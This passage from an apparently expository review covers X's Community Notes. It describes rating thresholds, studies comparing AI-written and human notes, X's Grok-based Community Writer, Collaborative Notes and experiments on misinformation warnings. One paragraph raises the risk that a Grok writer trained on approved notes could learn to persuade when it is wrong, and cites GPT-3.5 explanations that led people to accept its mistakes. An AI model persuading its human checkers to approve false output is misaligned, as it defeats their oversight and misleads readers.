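These rules seem to keep out most bad notes, at least about COVID-19 and vaccines. In research cited by Miller and colleagues, 97% of a sample of notes on those subjects were entirely accurate. But the rules also keep out many good notes. DiResta (2026) writes in *Briefing* that 88% of all notes have too few ratings for a verdict. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show one, and looks for a better selection rule.

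Good corrections can also fail because the subject is too partisan. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes an example from the Los Angeles mayoral election, when right-wing influencers claimed that changing vote totals on the Associated Press website were evidence of rigging. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement disputed the claims, and fact-checkers quickly covered the story. People and AI writers both proposed notes, but none got enough agreement to appear.

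Notes that do appear are often late. *Needs More Ratings* reports that they have historically become visible after about 80% of a post's engagement has happened. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% once a post had a note. If a note reduced the remaining 20% of engagement by that much, it would prevent only about 9% of the total.

### Notes written by language models

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. Outside developers can run their own AI writers, which must pass quality checks before volunteers see their notes. X labels these notes as AI-generated, and they need the same approval from volunteers as any other note.

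This division of labour differs from routing, where people never see the labels that the model assigns with high confidence. On X, the AI finds evidence and writes the correction, and people judge it regardless of the model's confidence. The volunteers can therefore block a bad AI note, but if the AI misses a false post, someone else has to notice it and write the note.

Li and Bakker ran their own AI note writer from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok 4 Fast searched the web and X, and GPT-5 mini decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. GPT-5 mini skipped 29% of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading and another 7% for lack of evidence. The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. 42,521 volunteers gave these notes 108,169 ratings.

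| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Reached "helpful" status | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Reached "not helpful" status | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Helpfulness score from the same raters | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Would be "helpful" by those raters alone | 2.4% | 1.9% |

X showed a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human ones, but the AI could not see a post until enough users had requested a note, so people often wrote first and collected more ratings. For a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only raters who had judged every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher. The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance, and both percentages are low because so few ratings remained.

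When the same volunteer rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time. The AI note was rated higher 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2%, a small advantage for the AI notes.

On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, but for right-leaning raters the difference was only about 0.01. AI notes did best on posts about health and conspiracy theories, for which good sources are easy to find, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

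When volunteers gave reasons for their ratings, they praised AI notes more often than human notes for good sources and neutral language. They also called AI notes unnecessary more often, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Among critical ratings, volunteers marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human notes (24.0% and 22.6%). The AI notes may therefore have been better written and sourced without being more accurate.

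R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) reports a much larger advantage for AI notes. It covers 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts from September 2025 to March 2026. Of these, 18.0% reached helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes. However, the AI and human notes were often on different posts. In Li and Bakker's data, human notes on posts for which many users had requested a note also reached helpful status 18.0% of the time, about twice the usual human rate. Much of the platform-wide AI advantage may therefore come from writing notes on highly requested posts.

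In the R Street data, AI and human notes that got a verdict waited about equally long for it, with medians of 6.0 and 6.3 hours. But X needed only 304 ratings for each AI note that reached helpful status, compared with 908 for each human one, including ratings of notes that failed. If X paid volunteers the 20 cents per rating that Mendes and colleagues' Mechanical Turk workers earned, each successful AI note would cost about $61 and each human one about $182. Sending a post to five paid workers would cost $1, so X's method would be unaffordable without volunteers.

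### The platform as the main writer

X now runs the largest AI writer itself. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, describe this system, the Community Writer. In June 2026, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status. According to DiResta, six accounts run by X were writing 55% of the helpful notes by September.

The Community Writer takes posts from several feeds. The smaller feeds contain posts for which more users have asked for a note. The largest also includes posts with weaker signs of doubt, such as a reply asking Grok whether the post is true. Over four weeks in June, posts from the largest feed went through these steps:

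- The feed supplied 682,889 posts.
- A model that predicts which posts will get a helpful note kept 116,649.
- Two versions of Grok researched nearly all of these and drafted notes for 76,787.
- Other models rejected most of the drafts, leaving 8,981 posts with a submitted note.
- Volunteers' ratings gave 946 of those posts a helpful note.

Another model monitors incoming ratings and can delete a note after only three ratings if the note seems certain to fail. The filtering saves volunteers' time, and the Community Writer used only 22% of all ratings. But the models can filter out posts that deserve a note. The largest feed included 73.4% of the posts on which people had written helpful notes, and the first filter removed about a quarter of those, leaving 55.8%.

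Speed improved too. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time, excluding deleted notes. Half the posts in the largest feed reached it within about three hours of publication, compared with ten hours for the smallest feed.

People still write notes on many posts that AI writers miss. Among posts with a helpful note, 30% had no proposed AI note and 42% had no proposed human note. Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that volunteers were satisfied with the AI's note, but some volunteers might have written their own if the AI had not written one first.

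DiResta argues that X has taken back much of the power that Community Notes was meant to give its users. Miller and colleagues stress, in a paper published two weeks before her article, that the Community Writer follows the same rules as outside writers and that volunteers still decide which notes appear. Both points can be true, because outside developers have to pay for Grok and for access to X's posts, while X can afford to draft tens of thousands of notes. X's accounts had about the same success rate as other leading AI writers, around 9% including deleted notes, so scale explains much of their dominance.

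X trained one of its Grok writers on notes that volunteers had found helpful. This should teach it to write clearly and cite sources, but it could also teach it to be persuasive when it is wrong. In Si and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5's explanations led workers to accept its mistakes. Volunteers on X are in a similar position because they read the AI's argument before judging it. Li and Bakker's main results and X's both measure approval instead of agreement with fact-checkers, so they don't show how often volunteers approve a false AI note.

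AI writers can also have trouble reaching the best evidence. DiResta built one to correct rumours about the 2026 midterm elections and found that state and local government websites often block automated visitors. Officials may also explain an incident on Facebook, where her bot cannot read the post. It then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information. With a rumour like the one about Millbrook's water, an AI writer might be unable to open a health department notice that a resident could open in seconds.

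### Collaborative Notes

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which the AI model Grok drafts a note when an experienced note writer flags a post. Volunteers rate the draft and can suggest changes, and Grok decides whether to write a new version.

De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, examined all 19,146 versions written by 5 May 2026, on 10,600 posts, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. They compared them with ordinary notes from the same period:

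| | Human notes | AI notes | Collaborative Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached "helpful" status | 9.0% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Average number of raters | 75.6 | 33.1 | 25.7 |
| Median number of raters | 23 | 12 | 5 |

A shortage of raters may explain most of the low success rate. Miller and colleagues say a note effectively needs ten ratings to reach helpful status, but the typical Collaborative Note had only five raters across all its versions. At least half therefore had little chance of appearing, however good they were. Revision makes the shortage worse because each new version needs new ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. Collaborative Notes also took longer than ordinary notes to reach a verdict.

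The most common suggestions challenged a factual claim (40%) or questioned whether the post needed a note (21%). About 5% objected to the use of AI. Grok adopted 38% of suggestions that criticized a source but only 1% of those that expressed a value judgment.

Final versions scored higher than first drafts, which De and colleagues take as evidence that human feedback improves the notes. Some of the gain is probably a statistical effect. X replaces low-scoring notes most readily, and a low score based on a few ratings will often be followed by a higher one even if the new version is no better. De and colleagues also compare the first draft with the best version, but the highest of several uncertain scores will usually beat the first by chance. To measure the effect of feedback, X could randomly choose which notes to revise with volunteers' suggestions and which to revise without them.

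About 77% of the posts with Collaborative Notes had no other proposed note. These posts may be harder to address or matter to fewer people, and either could contribute to the low success rate.

### What readers do with a label

A correct verdict does little good if readers ignore it. In *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021) showed 1,473 Americans ten true and ten false headlines and asked them to rate from 1 to 6 how likely they would be to share each one. One group saw no warnings. A second group saw a warning on every false headline and was told that a system combining AI and crowd ratings had produced it. For a third group, each warning also explained how the system worked.

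Without warnings, people rated their likelihood of sharing true headlines about 0.27 points higher than false ones. Simple warnings widened this gap to 0.40 points, and warnings with explanations widened it to 0.48. Both increases were statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of warning was not. Explanations did not make people trust the warnings more.

The warnings had a small effect, lowering the average willingness to share false headlines by about 0.16 points. Some people in the warning groups did not remember seeing a warning, even though they were taking a survey and probably paying more attention than they would on social media.

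The experiment also cannot show whether attributing a warning to AI and a crowd changes its effect, because no group saw the same warning attributed to another source. Epstein and colleagues cite an earlier study in which warnings from fact-checkers or news media changed people's sharing more than warnings attributed to AI.

The warnings in the experiment were always right and never missed a false headline. A real system would sometimes flag true posts and miss false ones. Readers who see warnings on true posts may stop believing the warnings. If only some false posts have warnings, readers may also assume that posts without them have passed a check, which earlier researchers called the implied truth effect. This effect could be serious on X, where most proposed notes never appear.

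Many people also see a post before its note appears. Mehrotra (2026) reported in *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted* that X was working in July 2026 on a feature to notify users when a post they had liked, replied to or reposted received a note. The feature would not notify people who had only read the post.
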